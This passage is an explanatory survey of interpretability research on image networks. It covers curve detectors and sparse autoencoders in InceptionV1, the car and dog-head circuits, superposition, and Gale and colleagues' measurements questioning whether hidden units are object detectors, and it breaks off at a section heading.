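The gaps between the ten units looked like an imperfection of the network until Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, examined the layer with a sparse autoencoder. In symbols, the autoencoder approximates the activations x as follows:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, and fᵢ(x) measures how strongly that feature is present. Training minimizes the sum of the approximation error and a penalty on the size of the fᵢ, so most fᵢ are zero for any one image. For layer 3b, Gorton used eight times as many features as units and trained on the group of units with 5 by 5 filters, where the curve detectors are concentrated.

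Some of the features closely matched the known curve units. Others responded to drawn curves at several of the angles where no single unit did. The network represented these curves in mixtures of units, so studying only single units would miss them. The claim that curve detectors form a family is therefore more accurate for the layer as a whole than for the ten units.

Gorton also found that the double-curve unit 3b:359 splits mainly into three features, two that each respond to a single curve and one that responds to both. Despite this last feature, a further test suggested that the network does not treat the two curves as one thing.

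With a larger penalty, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features strengthened, so the double-curve feature is probably left over from imperfect training. On this evidence, the unit that seemed to fill two gaps is a mixture of two separate curve features.

Gorton presents these results as a very early report, with examples but no systematic tests. Training on only one group of units was also a shortcut. In a later autoencoder trained on the whole layer, many features were spread across groups, though the curve features were among the most concentrated, with up to about 80 per cent of their weight in the 5 by 5 group.

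A follow-up, *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024), removed the need to pick out the family by hand. Gorton ran the network on 32 versions of each picture, at sixteen rotations with and without a flip. She then trained a single list of features to predict the activations for all 32 versions from the activations for the unaltered picture. Each feature has 32 blocks of numbers, one per version, and comparing the blocks shows which changes leave the feature the same. The blocks match again only after a full turn for a curve feature and after half a turn for a line feature, which is the same symmetry that drawn curves and lines have.

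### Curves in a different kind of network

Olah and colleagues had also seen curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, but called their evidence for such similarities between networks anecdotal. All of these networks slide small filters over the image, and this shared design might be the only reason they all have curve detectors.

Unlike InceptionV1, a vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and lets each patch draw information from all the others. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a search through features that sparse autoencoders had found in three such networks. People labelled about 6,600 of these features by hand. In the second layer of one network, the paper reports curve detectors that each respond to one angle and together span all angles.

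This makes it more likely that representing curves is useful for any network trained on photographs. It gives little evidence about single units, because the detectors are features from an autoencoder rather than the network's own units. In the same study, people who didn't know which were which consistently found the features easier to interpret than the units.

### Ten detectors or one continuous code

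There may be no definite number of curve detectors in InceptionV1, even if Gorton's autoencoder finds more of them than there are curve units. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes a test on artificial data in which the activations were points on a circle. The autoencoder could slightly lower its training error by using more features, each covering a smaller arc. Because the angle of a curve is also continuous, an autoencoder with more features can divide it more finely and so find more curve detectors in the same network.

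In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, replaced the single directions with blocks, which are small groups of directions that switch on or off together. The size of a block's activation shows whether something is present, and the proportions of its numbers show which variant it is. In tests on artificial data built from known circles, spheres and similar shapes, blocks recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variance of each shape, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53 per cent.

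In InceptionV1, a single block stayed active for drawn curves at every angle. Fel and colleagues had allowed it 16 dimensions to see how many it would use. As a drawn curve turns through the angle θ, the block's output m(θ) moves along a closed loop, which they split into harmonics:

m(θ) = m₀ + Σ_ω (a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ)

The harmonic with ω = 1 repeats once per full turn, so it distinguishes an arch from an upside-down arch. The ω = 2 harmonic repeats every 180 degrees, so it has the same value for both. The ω = 3 harmonic repeats every 120 degrees. The three account for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance, 89 per cent in total. Fel and colleagues conclude that the ten units and Gorton's features are fragments of one continuous representation of angle, and that the large number of separate curve features comes from the method rather than the network.

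The harmonics don't establish this by themselves, because separate units with bell-shaped tuning curves produce them too. For example, a made-up unit with the activation ReLU(cos(θ − θᵢ) − 0.5) responds to curves within 60 degrees of its own angle θᵢ, and the first three harmonics of its tuning curve account for about 61, 30 and 8 per cent of the variance. A family of such units gives the same shares, however many there are and whatever their angles. The same activations can be described as ten separate detectors or as one continuous loop. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, similarly found that they could describe a language model's count of characters as a family of separate features or as one curved path.

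The stronger argument for the continuous description is that it is simpler: it needs one block, while the alternatives need ten units, some mixtures and a unit with two functions. It also explains why the angles between the units aren't special. The single units still matter to how the network computes, since ReLU acts on each separately and the next layer has a weight for each. If the units were arbitrary, it would be hard to explain the readable weights between curve units and the working copy built from those weights. So each of the ten units is a real working part, but we can learn little from their number about how the network represents curves, and a list of single units would have left out some of the curves.

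The curve units are also hard to classify in the debate about grandmother cells. Each responds only to curves within a range of angles, and the ranges of neighbouring units overlap, so the angle of a curve is represented by the relative activity of several units. Plaut and McClelland's method for distinguishing localist from distributed codes requires a list of separate items, but angles vary continuously and can't be listed.

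## The car detector built from wheels and windows, 2020

Many researchers accept that image networks detect curves but doubt that they detect cars. In *Zoom In* (March 2020), Olah and colleagues addressed this doubt with unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1, which responds to cars. They traced it to units in the previous layer that respond to parts of cars, and called this a circuit, meaning a set of features and the weights that connect them. It is probably the best-known circuit in an image network, although *Zoom In* devotes only a few paragraphs to it.

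### Reading a car from the weights

A weight deep in a network is hard to interpret until someone knows what the units at both ends respond to. In his 2020 talk, Olah compared a network to a computer program whose variables have lost their names, so a researcher has to work out the names before reading the program. His team used the computed pictures as names, because a picture of a dog's head is easier to remember than "4b:409".

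*Visualizing Weights* points out that even when the units have names, there are too many weights to look at together. Layer 4b has 512 units, so a 5 by 5 filter that draws on all of them has 12,800 weights. The weights from any single earlier unit form a grid of 25 numbers, which a researcher can read like a small map. If the earlier unit responds to wheels and the weights in the bottom row are positive, wheels at the bottom of the filter's window raise the later unit's total.

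*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes how the OpenAI team found the circuit. The team took the three units in layer 4b with the largest weights into the car unit, which are units 237 (windows), 373 (wheels) and 491 (car bodies). The weights show that the car unit responds to windows at the top of its filter and wheels at the bottom.

An invented unit with four inputs shows how such weights can detect a car. Each input is 1 if the part is present and 0 if not, and the total is

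2 × windows above + 2 × wheels below − windows below − wheels above − 3

| Picture | Total | Activation after ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upright car: windows above, wheels below | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | 1 |
| Upside-down car: wheels above, windows below | −1 − 1 − 3 = −5 | 0 |
| Wheels below, nothing else | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 |
| Windows and wheels both above and below | 2 + 2 − 1 − 1 − 3 = −1 | 0 |
| Bicycle parked under a shop window | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | 1 |

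The bias of −3 means the unit fires only when both parts are present, because either one alone adds only 2. The negative weights make it sensitive to the arrangement, so a jumble of windows and wheels doesn't activate it. The bicycle under the shop window still activates it, because the invented unit receives only the four inputs. An input for car bodies, like the real unit's, would help with this case. The real unit may still have false alarms, and reading three grids of weights is not a good way to find them.

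### Dog heads that face left or right

*Zoom In* also describes a circuit for dog heads, which spans four layers. To tell breeds apart, InceptionV1 must recognise heads facing left and heads facing right. Olah and colleagues found that it has a set of units for each direction, and that the two sets mirror each other, rather than units that respond to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. At each step over three layers, the units of one set have negative weights to the other. Units in the last layer then respond to heads facing either way.

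The simplest version of this has two inputs, L for evidence of a left-facing head and R for evidence of a right-facing one:

left = ReLU(L − R)
right = ReLU(R − L)
head = left + right

A head facing left (L = 1, R = 0) gives 1, and so does a head facing right. If the evidence for both is equally strong, they cancel and the result is 0. Olah and colleagues therefore compare the circuit to the logical operation XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They call the general pattern "unioning over cases".

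The weights also depend on position. Units for a head with a neck respond to the head only when it is on the correct side of the neck. In the last step, the region where a head excites the joined unit extends from the centre in a different direction for each set, so the snouts end up in the same place. Olah and colleagues report that some parts of heads also influence the later units without passing through either set.

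The dog-head circuit is supported by a removal experiment, which the car circuit lacks. Olah reported that removing the unit for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals that face right, as expected if the network uses the circuit. Removing a unit that was only correlated with dog pictures would not have this effect. His slides give no numbers, so it isn't clear how many animals the network misclassified or how much its performance on left-facing animals changed.

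### Where the car goes in the next layer

Layer 4d has no unit for cars alone, although layer 4c has a car unit. Olah and colleagues found that the car unit's output goes mainly to layer 4d units that seem to detect other things, in particular dogs. Their diagram shows three such units, numbers 241, 277 and 417. A car therefore raises the activation of several dog units.

If unit 447 is as selective as it looks, an observer could tell from that single unit in layer 4c that a picture shows a car, which is one of the things people mean by a grandmother cell. In the next layer, 4d, the observer would have to compare several units to tell a car from a dog. Whether a network has a car cell can therefore depend on the layer.

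Olah and colleagues use the car detector to explain units like 4e:55, which responds to both cat faces and car fronts. The network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them, so the mixing seems to serve some purpose rather than result from difficulty in separating them. They call this mixing superposition and suggest that it saves units. If cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer can distinguish them without a unit set aside for cars.

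### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer has only two units but has to represent cars, dogs and boats. It can give each a direction, at 120 degrees to the other two:

car = (1, 0)
dog = (−0.5, 0.87)
boat = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions for the features in the picture. A later layer computes each feature's value by taking the dot product of the activations and that feature's direction, then applying ReLU.

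| In the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Readings for car, dog, boat | After ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Dog | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Car and dog | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Car, dog and boat | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When a picture contains only one of the three things, the readings are exact, because ReLU removes the false readings of −0.5. When it contains two, both readings fall to half their proper strength, and when it contains all three, every reading falls to zero. Whether this is a good trade-off depends on how often the things appear together. If each appears in 1 per cent of pictures, independently of the others, then about 1 per cent of the pictures with any of them have more than one. If each appears in half of all pictures, that share rises to more than half.

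Activations in InceptionV1 can't be negative, so its layers can't use exactly this arrangement, but a similar one works. For example, three units could each reach 1 for their own breed of dog (terrier, poodle or hound) and 0.5 for a car. A later car unit that adds the three and subtracts 1 then gives 0.5 for a car and 0 for any single dog. Another later unit that takes the terrier unit minus half the sum of the other two gives 1 for a terrier and 0 for a car. The three units therefore represent four features, but a terrier beside a poodle falsely raises the car unit to 1.

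A layer of 512 units has at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of units.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training produces such arrangements. They made artificial data in which each feature xᵢ is zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Their network compresses the features x into fewer numbers h and tries to recover them:

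h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance. In one experiment, the network had 20 features and room for five. When all the features were usually present, it kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, it began to store more of them, starting with the less important ones. It first put them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, then in more complicated arrangements. A version without ReLU always kept only the top five.

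This showed that superposition can happen, and that it depends on ReLU and on features being rare. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" how far the results carry over to real networks. The car circuit doesn't settle the matter, because they define superposition as having more features than dimensions, and a diagram of one mixed feature can't show that. A layer of 512 units with exactly 512 features could mix them too, for no gain, if its features didn't line up with its units.

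### Three claims and their evidence

Olah and colleagues used the curve, dog and car circuits to support three general claims. The first is that features are the basic unit of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that people can understand them. A direction can be a single neuron or a combination of neurons, like the car feature in layer 4d. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third, which they call universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

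"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" deliberately stated its three claims about neural networks more strongly than the evidence allowed, and compared them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims are still part of biology, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

The first two claims had strong evidence for curves, where the team had tested the units in seven ways and rebuilt the circuit by hand. The team also had a less intuitive example, units that respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and smooth areas on the other. These units confused the team at first, but they make sense as a way to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. The evidence for whole objects was much weaker.

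Universality had the least support. The team had seen curve units and the units for fine and smooth detail in several networks, and some low-level features also formed in networks trained on places. But all of these features are low-level, and nobody had shown the same circuit in two networks. Olah and colleagues point out that units in two networks can tend to fire for the same pictures and still detect different things, such as the texture of fur and the body of a dog.

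### How much three inputs explain

*Zoom In* does not test the car unit with drawn cars, a labelled sample of weak activations or a hand-built copy. It argues that reading the weights is an easier test for high-level units than the methods it used on curves. Reading the weights is easier, but the result depends on the earlier units being labelled correctly. If unit 373 responds to dark discs in general, and not just to wheels, the same weights describe a detector for windows above dark discs.

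The published weights also leave out part of the calculation. In many branches of InceptionV1, one set of filters combines the previous layer's maps into fewer maps, which pass through a ReLU before a second set of filters processes them. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together to get one grid for each pair of units. They acknowledge that this leaves out the ReLU.

Suppose an intermediate unit computes wheels minus grass and feeds the car unit with a weight of 2. Multiplying the weights gives 2 for wheels and −2 for grass. On a lawn with no wheels and a grass activation of 5, grass would lower the car unit's total by 10 according to these weights. In the real network, the ReLU changes the intermediate total from −5 to 0, so the grass has no effect. The error matters most for negative weights, which make a unit sensitive to arrangement.

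Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, criticised the car circuit. They asked what justified choosing these three connections, how much of the car unit's behaviour would remain without the others, and how the network builds the wheel and window units. The first two questions are serious because the three connections contain only 75 of a possible 12,800 weights.

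Hamblin and colleagues made similar measurements on other units. They scored each grid of weights in a network by how much it affects a chosen unit on real pictures, removed the low-scoring grids, and compared the unit's activations on 2,000 ImageNet pictures before and after the removal. One unit in AlexNet's third layer depends on 12,864 grids, but the activations of a version with 13 grids correlated highly with the original's. The unit looked complicated in its computed picture, but the reduced version seems mainly to respond to a magenta dot at the middle right.

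Other units lost their behaviour quickly as grids were removed, so a small circuit may not be enough for the car unit. Scoring grids by the size of their weights worked worse than scoring them by their effect on pictures, because a large weight does nothing if the earlier unit is inactive on those pictures.

Hamblin and colleagues also tested a unit in AlexNet's fifth layer that responds to both terriers' faces and metal cylinders. They extracted two reduced networks, one that preserved the unit's response to terriers and one that preserved its response to metal. Each did poorly on the other's pictures, and the two shared grids in the first layer but few after it. When the pictures were divided at random instead, the two reduced networks were nearly the same. The unit therefore combines two separate calculations, as Olah and colleagues had proposed for cars and dogs. Hamblin and colleagues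 found it by searching for units whose strongest responses are to distinct groups of pictures, so the result doesn't indicate how common such units are.

### Circuits found by a program

Tracing circuits by hand is slow, and it lets the researcher choose which connections to show. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* deals with the second problem by letting readers see the 50 strongest connections of any unit they click on. Rajaram and colleagues wrote a program to do the tracing. For each unit m in one layer and n in the next, it computes

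|aₘ| · ∂‖aₙ‖/∂aₘ

where aₘ is the activation of unit m and ‖aₙ‖ is the overall size of unit n's activation map. The score is high if unit m is active and a change in it would also change unit n. The program averages the scores over a set of pictures and keeps the units in each layer that are most strongly connected to one another.

They ran the program on 100 photographs of taxis, minivans, pickups and sports cars, keeping five units per layer. It picked out the car unit in 4c and all three of its inputs in 4b. This strongly supports the hand-made circuit, because the program scores units by their effect on car pictures and does not use the names people gave them. It also picked out other units in both layers that respond to cars or parts of cars, so unit 447 is not the only car unit in its layer, and the hand-made circuit covers only part of what the network does with cars.

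To test whether such circuits affect the network's output, Rajaram and colleagues retrained InceptionV1 on pictures that each combine two ImageNet categories, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas. They then cut the connections of the units that the program had found for one category. After they cut the sports car circuit, the network no longer recognised the car in a picture of a sports car and a loafer, and it gave roughly equal probability to every class that includes a loafer.

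Removing units chosen for their large weights hardly changed accuracy, and neither did removing random ones. This is evidence against choosing units by weight alone, but Olah and colleagues did not rely only on weights when they traced the car circuit by hand. They started from one car unit and checked what its inputs responded to. In another test, Rajaram and colleagues found the units that respond to writing in CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text together. When they switched these units off, CLIP's accuracy on traffic lights with the wrong colour written over them rose from 3 to 87 per cent.

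Later work differs in what it counts as a part. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome*, use groups of similar image regions, each represented by a direction, so a part can be spread over many units. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, use single units and connect two of them if silencing the first lowers the second's activation and the same pictures excite both.

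In a 50-layer ResNet, removing the circuits found for a picture cut the network's average output score from 17.2 to 6.4, while removing the same number of units outside the circuits cut it only to 16.1. Tanks, minibuses and moving vans also shared one wheel circuit. That adds a little support for universality, since wheel units form in a second kind of network, but it doesn't show that they feed a car unit in the same way.

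Kwon and colleagues' method sets all negative influences to zero, so it can't find the inhibition between the left-facing and right-facing dog units, or weights that distinguish a car from an upside-down one. They acknowledge two other limits: some strong connections remain hard to interpret, and one concept may run through several circuits.

Žukowska (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, objects that methods of this kind identify which units matter without modelling the connections between them. The paper's alternative, for vision transformers, paints the object out of a picture, runs the network on both versions, and searches for the connections that need to carry the original activations while all the others carry those from the altered picture. These connections are between whole blocks of the network, so the method doesn't produce anything like "wheels below, windows above".

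### Unmixing the later layers

If layer 4d spreads its representation of cars across dog units, a sparse autoencoder should be able to find the car direction. In 2024, Gorton showed that some early-layer units that nobody could interpret help to represent interpretable features. The same year, Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to 5b, InceptionV1's last module, and found interpretable features in its mixed units, as well as a circuit linking 5b to the previous layer.

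In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the layers in between, 4a to 4e, which include those of the car circuit. Ordinary sparse autoencoders often have many features that never activate. Bozoukov reduced this problem by keeping only the 32 most active features at each position and setting the rest to zero. Each autoencoder has sixteen times as many features as its layer has units and was trained on about a billion activations.

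The features tend to lie in particular branches. Colour features in 4d are largely in a branch with 1 by 1 filters, and animal features are mostly in branches with 5 by 5 filters. In 4b, some of the animal features respond only to animals facing left and others only to animals facing right. Two of these feed a feature in 4c that responds to animal faces, much as in the dog-head circuit. The 4c feature is spread over many units, but about 40 per cent of its weight lies in the 5 by 5 branch, which has an eighth of the layer's units.

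Bozoukov gives examples but doesn't list all the features or count how many follow the pattern. The examples are mainly animals and colours, so the claim that started this work, that cars are represented in layer 4d's dog units, still rests on the original diagram.

Finding the right features may not be enough to read the circuits between them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that superposition also affects weights. If the next layer copies the activations of the two units that store cars, dogs and boats, the calculated weight from car to car is 1, as it should be, but the weight from car to dog is −0.5. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the car feature inhibits the dog feature.

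In two small networks trained from different random starts, the useful weights were positive in both, while the accidental weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic version, the two kinds overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights doesn't solve the problem. The researchers describe the work as very preliminary and suspect that accidental weights may be the main obstacle to understanding whole networks through their circuits. Avoiding these weights was their main reason for working on attribution graphs, which explain a model's behaviour on one example at a time.

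## The monarch butterfly unit and the case against object detectors, 2020

Most claims about lamp, wheel and car units did not include a count of how often the unit was wrong. Gale and colleagues counted these errors in AlexNet and concluded that image classifiers do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. Bowers, one of the group, had been defending grandmother cells in the brain since 2009, so hostility to the idea cannot explain the conclusion.

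### One unit and 1,241 monarchs

The researchers ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They recorded how strongly each photograph activated 5,210 units in the last convolutional layer (conv5) and the first two fully connected layers (fc6 and fc7). Leaving out the misclassified photographs probably makes the units look like better object detectors, because it removes many of the pictures that are hard for the network to classify.

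Unit 1199 in fc6 looks like a detector for monarch butterflies. Of the 60 pictures that excite it most, 59 show monarchs. That is 98 per cent, well above the 75 per cent that Zhou and colleagues required in 2014. But the collection contains 1,241 pictures of monarchs, and the other 1,182 excite the unit less. Its activations for monarchs range from the maximum of 95 down to zero, with an average of 39. Seventy-two of the monarch pictures, or 5.8 per cent, don't excite it at all. *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, reports that zero is the most common activation for a monarch and that the butterflies in those pictures are easy to recognise.

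### Stricter ways to score a unit

The group's strictest measure is localist selectivity. A unit is localist for a category if every picture in that category excites it more than any picture from another category does. None of the 5,210 units met this standard.

Recall at perfect precision is the fraction of a category's pictures that excite a unit more than any picture from outside the category, so a unit can score above zero without separating the whole category. If the 100 pictures that most excited a unit were monarchs and the next was a tiger lily, the unit would score 100/1,241, or 8 per cent. The highest score of any hidden unit was also 8 per cent, for unit 255 in fc7, another monarch unit, which scored 97 per cent on its strongest pictures alone.

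Informedness uses a threshold and counts both kinds of error:

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

Recall is the share of the category's pictures above the threshold, and specificity is the share of all other pictures below it. A unit that responds at random scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. For each unit, the researchers tried every category and threshold and kept the highest score. Unit 1199 scored 0.82 for monarchs. The highest score of any unit was 0.91, also for monarchs.

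A score of 0.82 equals a balanced accuracy of 91 per cent, higher than the 85.6 per cent of the aeroplane unit in VGG-16. Yet Gale and colleagues report that over 99 per cent of the pictures that activated unit 1199 above its threshold did not show monarchs.

Older measures also often give conflicting results. On the class-selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues, a unit gets a perfect score if it responds to a single picture and does not respond to any others, even those in the same category. Unit 0 in fc7 scored 0.813 on the index for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common category among the pictures that activated it most strongly was orangutans, at 14 per cent. Across all the units, the index had a correlation of only 0.38 with the share of a unit's strongest pictures that came from one category.

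### Why rare things produce false alarms

A unit can separate monarchs from other pictures well and still usually be wrong when it fires, because only one picture in 581 shows a monarch. If it fires for 1 per cent of the other 720,295 pictures, it gives about 7,200 false alarms. Only 1,241 pictures show monarchs, so at least 85 per cent of its alarms are wrong.

The table describes a hypothetical unit that fires for 90 per cent of monarchs and 8 per cent of everything else, which gives it an informedness of 0.82.

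| Monarchs among the pictures | Hits per 100,000 pictures | False alarms per 100,000 pictures | Alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 45,000 | 4,000 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 7,920 | 10% |
| 1 in 581 | 155 | 7,986 | 2% |

The false-positive rate usually means the share of pictures without a monarch that activate the unit, which is 8 per cent in every row. Gale and colleagues use "false alarm rate" for the share of pictures activating the unit that don't show a monarch, which is 98 per cent in the last row. Their figure of over 99 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the unit activates for almost every picture.

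The figure also seems slightly too high. If a unit's informedness is 0.91, at most 9 per cent of the other pictures can be above its threshold. That allows at most about 65,000 false alarms, or 98 per cent of all its alarms. The argument still holds after this correction, but a larger weakness is that informedness ignores how rare the category is. The threshold with the highest informedness can therefore admit 7,000 more false alarms to gain 13 more monarchs. This choice of threshold partly explains why the lowest share of false alarms for any unit was 96 per cent.

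At the other extreme, a threshold just below the top 60 pictures gives unit 1199 only one false alarm but catches only 5 per cent of monarchs. Most people would judge a detector somewhere between these two thresholds. Gale and colleagues suggest the reasonable standard that a detector should, at some threshold, have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. To meet it, a monarch unit would need to catch at least 621 monarchs and wrongly fire for fewer than about 0.2 per cent of the other pictures. The results at the two published thresholds don't show whether unit 1199 could do this.

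### The bus detectors

The group also tested all 49 units that Network Dissection, the automatic labelling program, had named "bus" in one layer of each of three networks. They used the first 100 pictures from each ImageNet category, 100,000 in all, of which 300 showed school buses, trolleybuses or minibuses. The table shows the unit with the highest IoU for buses in each network.

| Network and training pictures | IoU | Buses among the 100 strongest pictures | Average activation, buses | Average activation, other pictures |
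| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.11 | 0 | 72.5 | 22.8 |
| GoogLeNet, Places | 0.17 | 27 | 41.0 | 11.8 |
| VGG-16, Places | 0.15 | 53 | 157.6 | 15.2 |

No unit had more than 58 buses among the hundred pictures it responded to most strongly. In GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, about a third of the 25 "bus" units had none. Since buses made up 0.3 per cent of the pictures, 53 in the top hundred is well over a hundred times what chance would give. All 49 units responded more to buses than to other things on average, but most responded even more to something else, which the program's name for them doesn't show.

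Part of the gap may come from the change of test. The re-test uses only the label of the whole picture, so a bus in the background of a street scene may count as a false alarm.

### What people saw in the synthetic images

Images synthesised to activate a unit often look like recognisable objects in published examples, and Gale and colleagues tested how typical that is. They used a generator network to make 100 images for each of 3,299 AlexNet units and asked 333 online participants whether the images for a unit had an object, animal or place in common. Five or six people judged each unit.

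| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units for which at least 80% said "yes" | Of these, people's name matched the unit's most exciting picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| Output | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

People consistently saw an object in the images produced for under 5 per cent of the units in the two hidden layers. For these units, the object people named usually didn't match the category of the picture that activated the unit most. One of the matches was a conv5 unit. Everyone saw dogs in its images, and the photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever, but its category according to the class-selectivity index was "monitor".

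The survey probably undercounts units with a clear meaning. Participants had to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a unit for fur or curves would fail. Training ties each output unit to one category, but only 59 per cent of output units passed, so the survey misses many units that do stand for an object. The gap between 59 and 4 per cent is still too large to be due to the survey method alone.

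### How a perfect wheel detector would score

All these tests except the survey compare units with ImageNet's categories, and a unit may detect something that isn't one of them. Suppose that all 1,000 categories are the same size, and that 40 always show wheels and the others never do. A perfect wheel unit, scored as a minibus detector, would respond to every minibus, but also to lorries, bicycles and everything else with wheels. Its informedness would be 0.96, and 39 of every 40 alarms (97.5 per cent) would be false. The best monarch unit has similar scores, so these two measures can't distinguish a poor object detector from a perfect detector of something that many objects share.

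The pet unit that Oikarinen and colleagues use as an example has the same problem if a researcher names it "dog", because its responses to cats then count as errors. Gale and colleagues accept some of this. They write that unit 1199 responds to features that occur more often in monarchs than in other categories, but they don't identify the features. A patch of orange and black wing would fit that description, though a unit that responds to such patches would not be a monarch detector.

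Another defence is that weak activations hardly matter, because the next layer multiplies each activation by a weight. The published figures allow a rough check. Unit 1199 scores 0.92 on the class-selectivity index and has an average activation of 39.2 for monarchs, so its average for all other pictures must be about 1.6. Most of those pictures don't activate the unit at all, and the ones that do average about 10. When a picture of something else activates the unit, its effect on the next layer is therefore typically about a quarter of a monarch's.

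The weak responses, though, add up to far more than the strong ones. Monarchs account for only about 4 per cent of the unit's total output over all the pictures, whereas curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the output of the curve unit 3b:379. That 4 per cent is still more than twenty times monarchs' share of the pictures. But the network has to handle the weak responses too, and the 2014 results of Agrawal and colleagues make it hard to dismiss them as noise.

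The strict measures also give low scores to units that are clearly detectors. In the 2019 study, the output units averaged only about 5 per cent recall at perfect precision before the final softmax step, and the goldfinch unit, one of the best, scored 8.4 per cent. After softmax, the average was about 80 per cent and the goldfinch unit scored 95.2 per cent. Softmax compares the 1,000 units' totals for the same picture, so the goldfinch unit only needs a higher total than the other units on pictures of goldfinches. Before softmax, its total for a goldfinch had to be higher than its total for every picture of anything else in the collection.

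Gale and colleagues argue that the term "object detector" suggests a unit with more than 8 per cent recall at perfect precision. By that standard, most output units would not be detectors before softmax compares them. They had already written in 2019 that localist selectivity is too strict a measure and recall at perfect precision too narrow a one. In 2020 they concede that how selective a detector must be is "a terminological point".

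A unit's role in the network might describe it better than its name. According to the 2020 study, removing selective units does tend to harm the matching categories most, but this doesn't make them detectors. In his doctoral thesis, *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (2021), Martin, one of the group, noticed a gap in the ablation study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues. They had compared a unit's highest selectivity with the largest drop in accuracy for any category, without requiring both to concern the same category. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, Martin found that the category a unit was most selective for was rarely the one whose accuracy fell most when he removed the unit. This is weak evidence about a bed unit in a network with 365 kinds of place, because Martin's network had only ten categories and was 76 per cent accurate.

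### Selective units in small recurrent networks

Bowers and his co-authors had previously found perfectly selective units in recurrent networks, which take in items one at a time. At each step, a recurrent network feeds its hidden units' activations back to them, so it can keep earlier items in memory. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), Bowers, Vankov, Damian and Davis trained such networks, each with 200 hidden units, to remember lists of three-letter words. After the last word, the network had to switch on the output units for all the words in the list at once.

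Some units came to respond to a single word when the vocabulary had 30 words, and to a single letter when it had 300. The researchers measured the gap between a unit's lowest activation for words containing a letter and its highest activation for words without it, and called the unit localist if the gap was above 0.5. With the larger vocabulary, networks trained on single words had no localist units for letters. Those trained on lists of three had six on average, and those trained on lists of five or seven had 28.

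The researchers explain this by what they call the superposition catastrophe. Martin illustrates it with an old example by Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks, in which one unit stands for a triangle, one for a square, one for the upper half of the picture and one for the lower half. These units can represent one shape and its position, but if both shapes appear, all four switch on and nobody can tell which shape is on top. A University of Bristol announcement of the 2014 paper gives the contrasting example of one unit for MONICA and another for JOEY, which stay unambiguous when both are active.

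On this account, a network needs selective units if it must hold several things at once, and AlexNet doesn't need them because it classifies one picture at a time. The superposition that Olah and colleagues proposed for cars and dogs is a different idea, though it carries a similar risk when several things appear together.

Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, made the task harder by requiring the networks to recall the words in order, and tested them on all 1,000 possible words. In a network trained on lists from a 300-word vocabulary, unit 18 had an activation of nearly 1 for every word with a K and near 0 for other words. By a looser criterion, a gap of 0.1, the network had 33 selective units, which covered 23 of the 30 letters. It could also recall lists of words it had never seen. Networks trained on one word at a time had no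 selective units of this kind.

Networks trained on lists from a 30-word vocabulary also had no selective units, yet they recalled familiar words about as well. So having to hold several items at once is not enough to produce selective units. The 2015 paper suggests that with few words a network can resolve a blend by guessing the most likely familiar words, which would also explain why these networks failed on new words.

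Martin reports that removing a selective unit made the network fail on every word with the unit's letter in two cases and caused no loss in eight. The average loss was 25 per cent, which suggests that other units also helped to represent the letters.

### An attempt to repeat the result

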